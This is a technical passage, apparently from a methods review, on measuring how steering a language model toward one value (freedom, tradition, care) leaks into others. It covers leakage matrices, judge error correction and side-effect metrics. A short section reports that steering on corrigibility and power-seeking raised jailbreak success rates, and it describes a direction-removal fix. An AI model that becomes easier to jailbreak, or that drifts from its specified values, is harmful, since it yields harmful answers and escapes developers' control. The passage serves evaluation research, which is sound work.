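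The average difference for items with a bad record was only 0.077 because it combined differences in opposite directions. The difference was −0.359 for household chemicals and food additives, where the questions concerned the hazard directly, and +0.438 for brands and civic organisations, where they did not. Lee and colleagues chose this grouping after seeing the near-zero average, so it needs confirmation, but it is still a good reason to report F's scores by type of question. F might favour tradition on funerals and oppose it on careers, yet have an average near zero.

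A developer could adapt the pairing to values. In one version of the bakery question, the family has owned the shop for four generations, and in the other, the parents bought it last year. The family's income and need for help are the same in both. The difference between F's two scores estimates how much extra weight F gives to inheritance, because F's tone and the appeal of the job abroad affect both scores. The developer would then compare that difference with the baseline's.

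The two versions must not differ in any other way that matters, which is hard to achieve. For example, an old bakery may also seem a safer business. Lee and colleagues have the same problem, because part of the difference they found may come from how the real and invented names look.

### Why one output format is not enough

Even well-matched items can miss leakage if they all ask for the same kind of answer. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a system prompt to tell small models that they loved a particular animal or felt a particular emotion, then asked them to continue lists without words, such as lists of three-digit numbers. The trait slightly changed which digits the models wrote. Kim and Choi then banned the digit that a model overused most relative to a neutral prompt and generated the lists again. A new overused character appeared in 102 of 192 combinations of model,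 trait and format, but in none of the 24 runs that compared neutral prompts with one another.

Stricter bans pushed the trait into other outputs. When Kim and Choi forbade all digits, a model with a preference for snails wrote "Snail" repeatedly. When they forbade the name, it wrote "snai", and when they forbade the first three letters, it wrote "snill" and "snoo". They call this the balloon effect because suppressing the trait in one form makes it appear in another.

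Models that acquired the animal preference through fine-tuning behaved differently. Training had mainly taught them to favour the first fragment of the animal's name, so forbidding that fragment blocked the preference. The risk of displacement may depend on whether F is a prompt or a set of trained weights. The experiments used two models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and no value configurations, but they suggest that a developer who stops F from openly praising tradition should still check which options F lists first and which objections it raises.

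Kim and Choi's method of setting a threshold is useful for any format. They ran ten neutral system prompts, found the largest difference each produced, and doubled the median. Without this threshold, ordinary significance tests found 8 to 40 differences between two prompts unrelated to any trait. For F, the developer would score ten neutral system prompts on the tradition items. The resulting threshold would include the effect of changing the prompt at all, which rerunning F unchanged would not reveal. Each format needs its own threshold, since Qwen's was 0.50 percentage points on numbers and 5.83 on computer code.

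The researchers also calculated a *split-half ceiling*, the agreement between two random halves of data from the same prompt. Noise keeps these halves from matching perfectly, so other correlations should be compared with the ceiling rather than with 1. Suppose F's scores on individual items correlate at 0.60 between two halves of its replies, and at 0.45 between two wordings of its system prompt. The second correlation is 75 per cent of the ceiling. In Kim and Choi's Qwen model, the agreement between symbol patterns from original and reworded trait prompts was 44 to 93 per cent of the ceiling, while patterns for different traits showed no positive correlation.

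Multiple-choice items cost little to run, need no judge and have a much lower noise floor than chat replies. But a model may favour an option because of its position, as the model trained on the company policy did with C. The options also show F ideas that it might never have raised itself. Adding a "no preference" option is an unreliable fix. In Ren and colleagues' tests, it either left large shifts in place or, on OLMo-2-32B, reduced the intended effect to 13–29 per cent of its normal size.

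Results may not carry over even between two closed formats. An edit to the models' activations removed 56 to 86 per cent of the unwanted shift on seven-point ratings, but only 13 to 31 per cent on choices between two options. Open-ended items are closer to what users see and reveal the reasons behind a recommendation. If F and T both suggest a year abroad, only the written reply can show that F justified it by duty to the family. A sensible design would present each situation in both closed and open-ended form, with the scores reported separately. None of these studies has done that with the same value questions, so it is unknown how well the two scores would agree.

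### When the judge confuses neighbouring values

Open replies need a judge, and the judge may mistake one value for another. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) asked 20 language models to name the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts, with 100 texts for each of Schwartz's ten values. The models chose the reference label 68.3 per cent of the time. They often confused two values mainly in one direction. They labelled 29.5 per cent of the universalism texts as benevolence (care for people close to oneself), but only 2.9 per cent of the benevolence texts as universalism. Similarly, they labelled 13.7 per cent of the tradition texts as conformity and 2.3 per cent of the conformity texts as tradition.

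Both of these confusions stay within one of Schwartz's broad groups, so they would have little effect on a comparison of F, T and C. They would matter a great deal if the developer had one adviser for justice toward everyone and another for loyalty to friends, because the first would seem to leak heavily into the second. But more than half of all errors crossed between groups. Together, these errors overstated openness to change, F's group, by 4.9 points and understated conservation, T's group, by 3.0.

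Suppose a judge gives each reply one label, and its only mistake is labelling 10 per cent of tradition replies as care. In the invented figures below, T gives care replies exactly as often as the base model.

| Share of replies (%) | Tradition | Care | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, true | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Base model, as judged | 18 | 22 | 60 |
| T, true | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| T, as judged | 63 | 27 | 10 |

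T is 5 points above the base model on care in the judged figures, so it seems to have leaked toward C. This false reading equals the error rate times the rise in tradition (0.10 × 50), so it grows as T gets better at its own task.

A *confusion matrix* records how often the judge gives each label to replies of each true kind. With true shares $p$ and judged shares $q$, in the order tradition, care, freedom,

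$$\begin{pmatrix} q_T \\ q_C \\ q_F \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} p_T \\ p_C \\ p_F \end{pmatrix}.$$

Solving for $p$ corrects the error. T's true share of tradition is 63/0.9 = 70, and its share of care is 27 − 0.1 × 70 = 20. The same steps give the base model 20 for each value, so the apparent leakage disappears.

In practice the developer has to estimate the matrix from human-labelled replies. If the 10 per cent comes from 100 tradition replies, the true rate could plausibly be from 4 to 16 per cent, and the corrected change in care could lie between about −4 and +3 points. The labelled replies should come from the variants, because a judge may make different mistakes on T's replies than on text from other sources. Each judge also needs its own matrix, because error rates differ between judges. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled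 80 per cent of the universalism texts as benevolence, whereas Gemma-4-26B had low rates of most such errors and was 85.9 per cent accurate overall.

Human judgements are also an imperfect standard. Two human annotators chose the same value for only 62.4 per cent of the texts, even though Chetvergov and colleagues had selected texts on which two language models agreed. The annotators probably disagreed partly because a text can express more than one value. The reference label was among the models' first three choices 89.2 per cent of the time, so asking a judge to rate every value separately may lose less information than asking for a single label.

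A second judge from a different company is a further safeguard, because the choice of judge can reverse a result. When Deng had language models compare the writing style of the adapter with that of the search system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the adapter in 59.8 per cent of 750 comparisons, but Amazon's Nova Premier preferred it in only 45.9 per cent.

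## Building a leakage matrix

Once the developer has test items for freedom, tradition and care, each of the three advisers answers all three sets. The scores form a *leakage matrix*, a table with a row for each active configuration and a column for each configuration's test set. Let $s_{ij}$ be variant $i$'s score on configuration $j$'s tests, which here is the share of items on which the variant's answer favours configuration $j$'s value. Let $b_j$ be the base model's score on the same tests. Suppose the scores are as follows.

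| | Freedom test | Tradition test | Care test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| F | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| T | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

Each adviser's score on its own test shows whether its configuration works at all. Leakage appears in the other cells. T, for example, favours care 12 points more often than the base model does. Whether that is a lot depends on how far a configuration built for care moves the same test, so one way to normalise the rise is to divide it by C's own:

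$$L_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij} - b_j}{s_{jj} - b_j}.$$

An $L$ of 0 means no change from the base model, 1 means that the variant favours the value as much as the adviser built for it does, and a negative $L$ means that the variant favours the value less than the base model does. For T on the care test, $L$ is 0.12/0.40, or 0.30.

| | Toward F | Toward T | Toward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | −0.30 | 0.05 |
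| T | −0.44 | 1 | 0.30 |
| C | −0.04 | 0.10 | 1 |

T leaks 0.30 toward C, but C leaks 0.10 toward T, so the developer has to measure both directions. F and T repel each other, as expected of values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. If T's specification allows a rise of 0.05 on care, perhaps because the two values are legitimately related, the developer subtracts 0.05 from the measured rise before computing leakage. T's leakage toward C then falls to 0.07/0.40, or about 0.18.

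The formula is only an illustration, and the developer should publish the raw scores beside it. Like any comparison with a sibling, its result depends on the sibling's training. If C scored 0.98 on care, for example, T's leakage would fall from 0.30 to 0.25. An error in the base model's score also affects a whole column. If the base model's true score on care were 0.45, T's leakage toward C would be 0.38 and F's would be 0.16, three times F's figure in the table.

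### How many items a cell needs

T's rise of 12 points may also be an accident of which items the developer happened to write. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test items as a random sample from all the questions that someone might have asked. For a score $s$ on $n$ independent yes-or-no items, the standard error is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. When two scores come from separate samples, the squared errors add:

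$$\mathrm{SE}_{T-B} = \sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{100} + \frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{100}} \approx 0.070.$$

With 100 items per score, T's rise is therefore about 1.7 standard errors, short of the 1.96 that a conventional 95 per cent test requires. Using 400 items per score halves the standard error, so the same rise is 3.4 standard errors.

The developer can do better without writing more items, because T and the base model can answer the same ones. Some items favour care whoever answers them, and comparing the two models item by item removes that shared variation. Miller's formula for paired scores is

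$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_T^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\,r\,\mathrm{SE}_T\,\mathrm{SE}_B},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across items. If $r$ is 0.5, the standard error on 100 items falls to 0.049 and T's rise becomes 2.4 standard errors. In that case, T switches to care on about 19 of the 100 items and away from it on about 7. The other 74, on which the models agree, no longer add noise to the comparison. Variants of one model probably agree on many items, so pairing should help here.

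Collecting several replies to each item reduces the error too. In an example of Miller's where the items' pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, two replies per item cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of replies can cut it by more than two thirds, because extra replies don't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that combining pairing with averaging over replies can detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison.

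These formulas do not hold when items are rewordings of the same situation. If the 100 items are 25 situations in four wordings each, and the answer never depends on the wording, the unpaired standard error doubles and T's rise is less than one standard error. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored this grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases, to estimate the error.

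### When the ratio becomes unstable

Another weakness of the normalised score is that its denominator is also an estimate. Suppose C's configuration barely works, so C scores 0.56 on the care test instead of 0.90. T's rise is still 0.12, but its leakage is now 0.12/0.06, or 2.0, which implies that T's configuration raises the care score twice as much as the one built for care. With 100 separate items per score, C's rise of 0.06 has a standard error of 0.07. A result one standard error lower would make the denominator −0.01 and T's leakage −12.

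When the denominator is less than about two standard errors from zero, the data cannot rule out a ratio of any size. The developer should then leave the normalised cell blank and report the raw difference. A failed configuration still needs its column because other configurations may move toward its values even if it does not.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, met a similar problem when they measured the side effects of steering vectors. They divide the intended improvement on a test by the room left for improvement, but leave side effects as raw changes. If they divided side effects in the same way, a one-point change on a test where the unsteered model scores 99 per cent would count as much as a 100-point change on a test where it scores zero.

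They also report the ratio of intended improvement to side effects, which can be high even when a method achieved little. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the best ratio was 9.7 for suppressing refusals of harmful requests and 8.4 for reducing bias. But the refusal method closed more than half of the gap to a perfect score, while every bias method closed less than a fifth.

### One number for a whole row

Siu and colleagues steered three small models toward five targets, such as less bias or fewer invented facts, and tested them on 18 datasets covering nine areas of safety. They summarise all the side effects of one vector as its *entanglement*. If $y_d$ is the unsteered model's score on dataset $d$, $y_d'$ the steered model's, and $D$ the set of datasets outside the target area, then

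$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}(y_d' - y_d)^2}.$$

Squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling and gives large changes extra weight. It also removes the direction of each change, so entanglement measures off-target drift rather than leakage. The three advisers score 0.107 (F), 0.165 (T) and 0.038 (C). F's score is almost three times C's, but nearly all of it comes from F's move away from tradition. C moved further toward another adviser's values, by 0.05 compared with 0.02 for F.

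The loss of direction matters in their results as well, because steering against answers that contradict a supplied text moved Gemma-2-2B to the political left and Llama-3.1-8B to the right. Entanglement was highest for social behaviours, such as flattering the user, and for moral and political judgement, and stayed below 2 per cent for reasoning.

Methods with the same target can also have different side effects. Siu and colleagues used two methods to stop Llama-3.1-8B from inventing facts. One, contrastive activation addition (CAA), takes the difference between average activations, as in F's steering vector. The other, principal component analysis (PCA), takes the direction along which the activations vary most. Both achieved the target, but the model contradicted a supplied text less often with PCA and more often with CAA. The methods also differ in their training prompts and in where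 they apply the vector, so the cause of this difference is unclear. A leakage matrix for advisers made with one method may therefore be wrong for advisers made to the same specifications with another.

The vector's strength and layer matter too. By default, Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the model's next-word probabilities on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled when they steered refusals or hallucinations. Applying the vector only to prompts that resembled the target kind gave similar benefits with less entanglement, except for bias, where ordinary prompts looked too much like the target ones. F could likewise activate its vector only when someone asks for advice, if the model can recognise such questions.

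### A matrix of 67 behaviours

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) presents a far larger matrix, covering 67 assistant behaviours such as empathy, initiative, giving examples and strictness in refusing requests, on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. None of these behaviours is a value configuration, but the method would also apply to steering vectors like F's.

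For each behaviour, the researchers computed a steering vector from about 50 pairs of prompts. They then found the widest range of strengths at which the model still wrote coherent text and chose five evenly spaced strengths from that range. At each strength, the model replied four times to each of 96 prompts. The prompts came from six settings, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests, to give each behaviour a chance to appear. An LLM judge scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

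For each prompt $p$, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 20 scores for behaviour $j$ as they varied the strength of vector $i$. The slope $\hat\beta_{ijp}$ is the change in score per unit of strength. Averaging over the $P$ prompts and multiplying by the width $w_i$ of the range gives the total effect:

$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i \cdot \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\hat\beta_{ijp}.$$

For example, if the judged empathy of replies rises steadily from 2.0 at the lowest strength to 2.4 at the highest, $\Delta$ is 0.4. This measure uses all five strengths and does not divide by another variant's score, so a weak configuration cannot make it extremely large. However, it does not show how 0.4 compares with the effect of a vector made for empathy, and effects in different rows come from different ranges of strength.

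Every behaviour had a column in the matrix, but it had a row only if its vector reliably changed that behaviour. This left 52, 52 and 47 rows for the three models.

The matrix's 52 rows contain 3,432 off-diagonal cells. Even if steering had no side effects, testing each cell at the 5 per cent level would flag about 172 of them. Ong and colleagues therefore used the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which limits the expected share of false findings among the flagged cells to 5 per cent. It ranks the $m$ cells from the smallest $p$-value to the largest, finds the last rank $k$ at which $p_{(k)} \le 0.05\,k/m$, and flags every cell up to that rank. On Gemma-3-4B, it flagged 1,124 cells, of which no more than about 56 should be false findings.

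The researchers rebuilt each matrix from two separate halves of the prompts, and the rank correlations between halves were 0.73, 0.84 and 0.86. The 100 largest effects had the same sign in both halves at least 99 per cent of the time. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength, but this control covered just six cells and one random seed. In *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), which steers how a model trades one value against another, individual random directions sometimes caused large changes, so F's matrix would need its own control with several random vectors.

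The judge is the least certain part of the method. A second judge from another company's model family ranked replies almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93 on the subset it scored. But when one researcher rated replies for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement with the judge reached the preset standard of 0.70 on only four.

### Side effects follow a few patterns

Side effects were common. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the tested pairs of behaviours passed the false-discovery test, or an average of 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median size of these side effects was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering toward detecting harmful intent affected 9.

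The behaviour measured (the column) alone explained 34 to 49 per cent of the variation in the size of side effects, while the vector used (the row) alone explained only 5 to 15 per cent. Some behaviours seem to change under almost any steering. If the care test measures one of these, several advisers might appear to leak toward C simply because their answers about care are easy to change. A neutral control or random vectors would help detect this.

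A single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse replies, accounted for about 64 per cent of the variance on all three models. Vectors at one end made the model volunteer suggestions, give examples and explain background, while those at the other end made it keep its answers short and punchy.

Reply length explained at most 19 per cent of the measured effects, so a judge's preference for long answers does not fully explain the pattern. Overlapping rubrics do not fully explain it either, because the strongest pattern in the scores of unsteered replies accounted for only 8.6 to 10.0 per cent of the variance in those scores.

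This pattern could be mistaken for leakage between value configurations. Suppose F's vector makes the model elaborate more, and longer explanations mention more of the people whom a decision affects. F's score for care could then rise even if the model gives those people no more weight. The developer can check for this by adding a column for elaboration to the matrix and by testing a vector that changes only how much the model elaborates. Removing the main pattern would not be enough, since about half of the significant effects in the study lay mostly outside it.

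### Why similar vectors can have different effects

Measuring every cell takes a lot of computing. Each of Ong and colleagues' matrices required about 128,000 steered replies. A cheaper approach is to compare the vectors themselves, usually by *cosine similarity*:

$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}.$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. If F's vector had a cosine near zero with C's, the developer might conclude that F will not leak toward C.

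The study gives little support for that conclusion. For behaviours left out of the fit, cosine similarity explained 6, 1 and 19 per cent of the variance in side effects on the three models. The researchers also tried five variants of the measure. The best explained 23 per cent, but the best variant differed between models, and choosing it required the measured matrix it was supposed to replace. A vector's low cosine similarity with the model's refusal vector was no evidence that it would leave refusals unchanged.

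Part of the problem is that cosine similarity is the same in both directions, whereas side effects need not be. Among pairs where steering each one significantly changed the other, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A stricter test confirmed the opposite signs in all 39 such pairs on Gemma-3-4B, 89 of 90 on Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 on Qwen.

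To predict these effects, Ong and colleagues separate the vector that causes a behaviour from the direction that detects it. They train a linear probe $r_j$ to predict the judge's score for behaviour $j$ from the activations at a later layer. A second component, the *propagation map* $W$, estimates how a change at the layer where they add the vector will look by the time it reaches that later layer. They fit both on 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary replies, without any steering. The forecast is

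$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j.$$

The forecast effects between two values can have opposite signs, as in this invented two-dimensional example. Let thoroughness have the vector (1, 0) and the probe (1, −1), and let disclosing uncertainty have the vector (0.6, 0.8) and the probe (0.5, 1). Suppose the propagation map changes nothing. The cosine between the vectors is 0.6 in both directions, but the forecast effect of thoroughness on disclosure is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 0.5, and the effect of disclosure on thoroughness is 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2.

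In the tenth of cells where the method predicted the largest effects, it got the direction right 68, 78 and 71 per cent of the time on the three models. Always guessing the more common direction scored 50 to 58 per cent. Cosine similarity got 66, 75 and 67 per cent right in the tenth of cells where its own predictions were largest, and the differences between it and the method were too small to distinguish from zero.

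The propagation method did rank the side effects better than cosine similarity overall. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. The propagation method also worked for behaviours that have a probe but no working vector. Both methods fell far short of 0.79 to 0.91, the highest correlation possible given the noise in the measurements.

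These forecasts can help a developer decide which cells to measure first. They cannot justify skipping the rest, because the tenth of cells with the largest predicted effects contained only 18 to 23 per cent of the largest measured effects. The average effect of other vectors on the same behaviour was a better predictor of an effect's size, but calculating it requires a measured matrix.

### From single values to whole configurations

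A literature search found no published leakage matrix over whole value configurations. The nearest match is by Abootorabi and colleagues, who steer toward one of 20 Schwartz values at a time and measure the effect on the others. *Constitutional Value Potentials* also comes close. It takes ten pairs of competing values and tests each pair while applying the direction fitted to each of the others. In 86 per cent of the 90 combinations, the judged balance between the tested values shifted by more than 10 points. This suggests that side effects between values are common, though the random directions in the same study are a reason for caution.

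A developer has to measure each complete configuration, such as "freedom first, then care, with little weight on tradition", because adding up rows from a single-value matrix does not give the row for the combination. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) steered a model toward several values at once and found that opposed values did not combine evenly. For example, conformity dominated hedonism. When it assigned different strengths to five values, the one with the highest setting largely determined the result, and negative settings mostly weakened a value instead of reversing it.

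For three advisers, that means twelve sets of answers, including the base model's. But the work grows with the square of the number of configurations. With 100 configurations and 400 items for each, the variants would have to write four million replies. Ong and colleagues reduced the number of replies by testing every vector on the same prompts and scoring each reply for all the behaviours. With 400 shared items, 100 configurations would need only 40,000 replies, although the judge would still have to make four million ratings. Sharing items also makes the test less sensitive, since a question that sets freedom against tradition may reveal little about how much weight an adviser gives to fairness or ambition.

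## Checking whether steering toward one perspective changes others

A leakage matrix records how far each adviser's scores moved, but a variant can move a long way without reaching the intended perspective. The developer therefore has to check whether the model moved, whether it reached the intended perspective, and whether anything else changed.

### Movement toward a human target

Wu and Bodhwani give a measure of movement for cases where people who hold a perspective $g$ have answered the same questions as the model. Let $P_0$ be the unconfigured model's distribution of answers, $P_g$ the configured model's and $H_g$ the people's. If $D$ is a distance between distributions, such as total variation, then

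$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, H_g) - D(P_g, H_g)$$

is positive when the configuration has brought the model closer to the people. Suppose 70 per cent of people who put tradition first would tell the woman to take over the bakery. The base model gives that advice 40 per cent of the time and T gives it 60 per cent of the time. The distance falls from 0.30 to 0.10, so $\Delta$ is 0.20. If T gave that advice every time, the distance would be 0.30 again and $\Delta$ would be zero, although T had moved by 60 points.

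A positive $\Delta$ does not show that T moved toward tradition in particular. If 60 per cent of people who put care first would also choose the bakery, because the parents need help, then T's $\Delta$ toward care is also 0.20. T may also have changed its advice about tax forms, which $\Delta$ does not measure.

Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask for more evidence of specificity. The improvement should persist when the configuration is reworded, unrelated abilities should not change, and the model's answers should stay almost the same on questions where groups of people hardly differ. The last condition guards against stereotypes. If traditional people choose a phone contract much as everyone else does, but T gives distinctive answers about phone contracts, then T shows a difference that the people themselves don't.

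### Requested and actual movement

Few developers have survey answers from people who match their specification. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, replace the human target with a point that the request defines. The point lies in a *goal space* with one axis for each of four text attributes, which are reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They compute each attribute with a formula and rescale the results to run from 0 to 1.

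A language model receives a text at point $z_0$ with a request to move it to $z^*$, and its rewritten version lands at $\hat z$. The *steering error* is the distance between $z^*$ and $\hat z$. Chang and colleagues split it into a part $e_\parallel$ along the line of the request and a part $e_\perp$ at right angles to it:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{e_\parallel}{\lVert z^* - z_0\rVert}, \qquad \text{side effect} = \frac{e_\perp}{\lVert \hat z - z_0\rVert}.$$

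Miscalibration is how far the text overshoots or undershoots the requested change, divided by the distance requested. The side effect, called orthogonality, is the amount of unrequested change divided by the distance the text actually moved.

The same arithmetic works for F, which scored 0.85 on freedom and 0.15 on tradition in the leakage matrix. The base model is at (0.40, 0.30). Suppose F's specification sets a target of (0.80, 0.30), which leaves tradition unchanged. F ended 0.05 above the target on freedom and 0.15 below it on tradition. The steering error is $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.15^2}$, or 0.158. Miscalibration is 0.05/0.40, or 0.125. F moved a distance of 0.474 from the base model, so the side effect is 0.15/0.474, or 0.32. Like entanglement, the side effect has no sign, so a rise of 0.15 on tradition would have produced the same figure.

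Chang and colleagues paired each of 64 texts with 32 requests drawn evenly from the goal space. Logs of real conversations, by contrast, contain mostly common combinations, such as longer and more formal, and few rare ones, such as shorter and more formal. Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random results. Its median side effect was 0.718, the lowest of any model they tried. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones, but their side effects were almost as large. Telling a smaller model to change nothing else did not fix its side effects.

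To see where the side effects came from, the researchers looked at just reading difficulty and formality. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B for a harder text without mentioning formality, it usually made the text more formal too. This does not follow from the formulas, which calculate difficulty from the length of words and sentences and formality from the parts of speech. The steering error was 0.404 when a request moved both attributes in the same direction and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions. A small follow-up analysis on Llama-3.1-8B suggests that the model contributes to the link between the two attributes, since the source texts and instructions did not fully account for it.

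Reinforcement learning on these two attributes cut Llama-3.1-8B's average steering error from 0.300 to 0.119 but left the side effect about the same (0.147 before, 0.160 after). The figure before training is artificially low because the model returned the text unchanged in 13.2 per cent of cases, which avoided any side effect. An F that barely works would show small side effects for the same reason. Training also reduced the gap in side effects between same-direction and opposite-direction requests from 0.114 to 0.005. This does not reflect better control, because the change came almost entirely from side effects increasing for same-direction requests (0.216 to 0.322), while they hardly decreased for opposite-direction requests (0.330 to 0.317).

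No formula scores respect for tradition, so a goal space for the advisers needs judges. *VALUEFLOW* compares two ways of using language models as judges. When the models rated texts from −10 to 10, the sign of the score differed between models 48 per cent of the time, meaning that one model read a text as supporting a value and another read it as opposing that value. When the models ranked texts against one another instead, the rate fell to 29 per cent, and agreement with human labels rose from 82.5 to 86.8 per cent. But the ranking method fits a separate scale for each value, so two points on freedom need not equal two points on tradition. Any distance that combines the axes therefore depends on how the developer matches the scales.

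### The net steering effect

A judge can avoid the problem of scales by deciding only which of two replies gives a value more weight. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, compare a steered reply with an unsteered one in this way, once for each of $K$ values. For a target value $i$, the *net steering effect* is

$$\text{NSE}_i = P(\text{steered wins on } i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} P(\text{steered wins on } j).$$

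They call the first term the target effect and the second the spillover. A tie counts as half a win, so a 50 per cent win rate means no change on average.

Pan and colleagues tested the measure on questions about climate change, with four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and concern for future generations. They made each value's steering vector by contrasting a persona prompt that stressed the value with a neutral prompt. On Llama-3.2-3B the vectors overlapped heavily, with cosine similarities between 0.54 and 0.87. They attribute most of the overlap to a general tendency to sound opinionated, which all four personas share.

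Their remedy uses the *Gram matrix* $G$, which holds the dot product of every pair of vectors. Suppose F's and C's vectors both have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6. Adding F's vector alone moves the activations by 1 along F's direction and by 0.6 along C's. If $w$ lists the movement the developer wants along each direction, the corrected strengths are

$$\alpha = G^{-1}w = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.6\\ 0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}1.56\\-0.94\end{pmatrix}.$$

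The developer adds 1.56 times F's vector and subtracts 0.94 times C's. Movement along F's direction is then 1.56 − 0.6 × 0.94, or about 1, and movement along C's is 0.6 × 1.56 − 0.94, or about 0. The correction needs no training and almost no computation.

The table gives the results on 200 questions for the persona vectors and for PCA vectors.

| Vectors | Target effect (%) | Spillover (%) | NSE (points) |
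|---|---|---|---|
| Persona, plain | 55.2 | 49.4 | 5.9 |
| Persona, corrected | 56.8 | 42.9 | 14.0 |
| PCA, plain | 53.3 | 49.6 | 3.7 |
| PCA, corrected | 57.5 | 49.5 | 7.8 |

The persona vectors seem to gain most from the correction, but their target effect rose by only 1.6 points. The rest of the gain came from spillover falling from 49.4 to 42.9 per cent. Since 50 per cent means no change, plain steering left the other values roughly unchanged on average, while the corrected version pushed them down. This is useful if a developer wants contrast between values, but if F should leave care unchanged, it is a new side effect, even though it raises the NSE. The PCA vectors improved more cleanly, with a higher target effect and no change in spillover.

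The NSE can be positive even when the target doesn't rise. When Pan and colleagues used corrected persona vectors to steer toward concern for future generations, the target effect was 48.8 per cent, slightly below the level that indicates no change. The NSE was still 2.7 points because the other values fell further. The developer should therefore publish the target effect and the spillover separately, with a figure for each value.

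The correction also helped on two larger models, though by only 2 to 5 points. A plain instruction to emphasise the target value reached an NSE of 16.9 points, statistically indistinguishable from corrected steering, and combining the two reached 27.7. For requests that mixed several values, corrected steering beat plain steering by 4.5 points, which could have been chance. These effects are modest and the judging is noisy, since two judge models agreed only moderately on individual comparisons. The correction guarantees that the directions are independent in the activations, but steering toward one value may still change how others appear in the replies. The study of 67 assistant behaviours found that overlap between vectors predicted side effects poorly, so the developer has to test the corrected variants as well.

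### Side effects outside the list of values

The NSE covers only the values that the developer thought to list, and such a list would probably omit resistance to jailbreaks (messages written to get a harmful answer out of a model that would normally refuse). In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered three models on corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness, and measured how often jailbreaks succeeded.

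| Average jailbreak success (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Steered | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Steered, known refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Steered, learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Steering made every model easier to jailbreak. In the worst case on Llama, the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.7 to 51.2 per cent. Earlier work had located a direction in the activations that controls refusal, but removing it from the steering vector helped little. Li and Kasneci instead search for the direction whose removal best restores refusals, while limiting how far the intended effect may change and how often the model may refuse harmless requests.

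Their success matters because if a developer can remove most of an unwanted change and keep the intended effect, the two are separable, and nobody can defend the unwanted change as a necessary part of the configuration. On both Qwen models, however, the corrected vector left the model harder to jailbreak than it had been without steering. Their objective penalises a loss of refusals but not a gain. A stricter model is usually welcome, but the increase in refusals still counts as a change when testing whether steering left refusals unaffected.

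### When values are related in people

People's values don't change independently, as they would in the ideal F described so far, which gains on freedom and stays the same on everything else. Schwartz's circle orders the ten basic values by what acting on them leads to. The order is self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, then conformity and tradition side by side, benevolence, universalism, and back to self-direction. Someone who moves abroad to live as they please gives up some of the family's customs, so self-direction and tradition conflict. Looking after one's parents can serve both tradition and benevolence, which are close together on the circle.

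F's fall from 0.30 to 0.15 on tradition is therefore hard to classify. It could be off-target drift or part of putting freedom first, depending on the question F is answering. It isn't leakage toward T, because F moved away from T's values. When the woman must choose between the bakery and the job abroad, giving freedom more weight means giving tradition less, so the fall is what the developer asked for. But when a couple who want a church wedding ask how to plan one, respecting their freedom means helping them with the ceremony, so a lukewarm answer would be drift. The developer should score these two kinds of question separately. A forced choice between freedom and tradition can't be used to measure the coupling, because any gain for freedom is automatically an equal loss for tradition.

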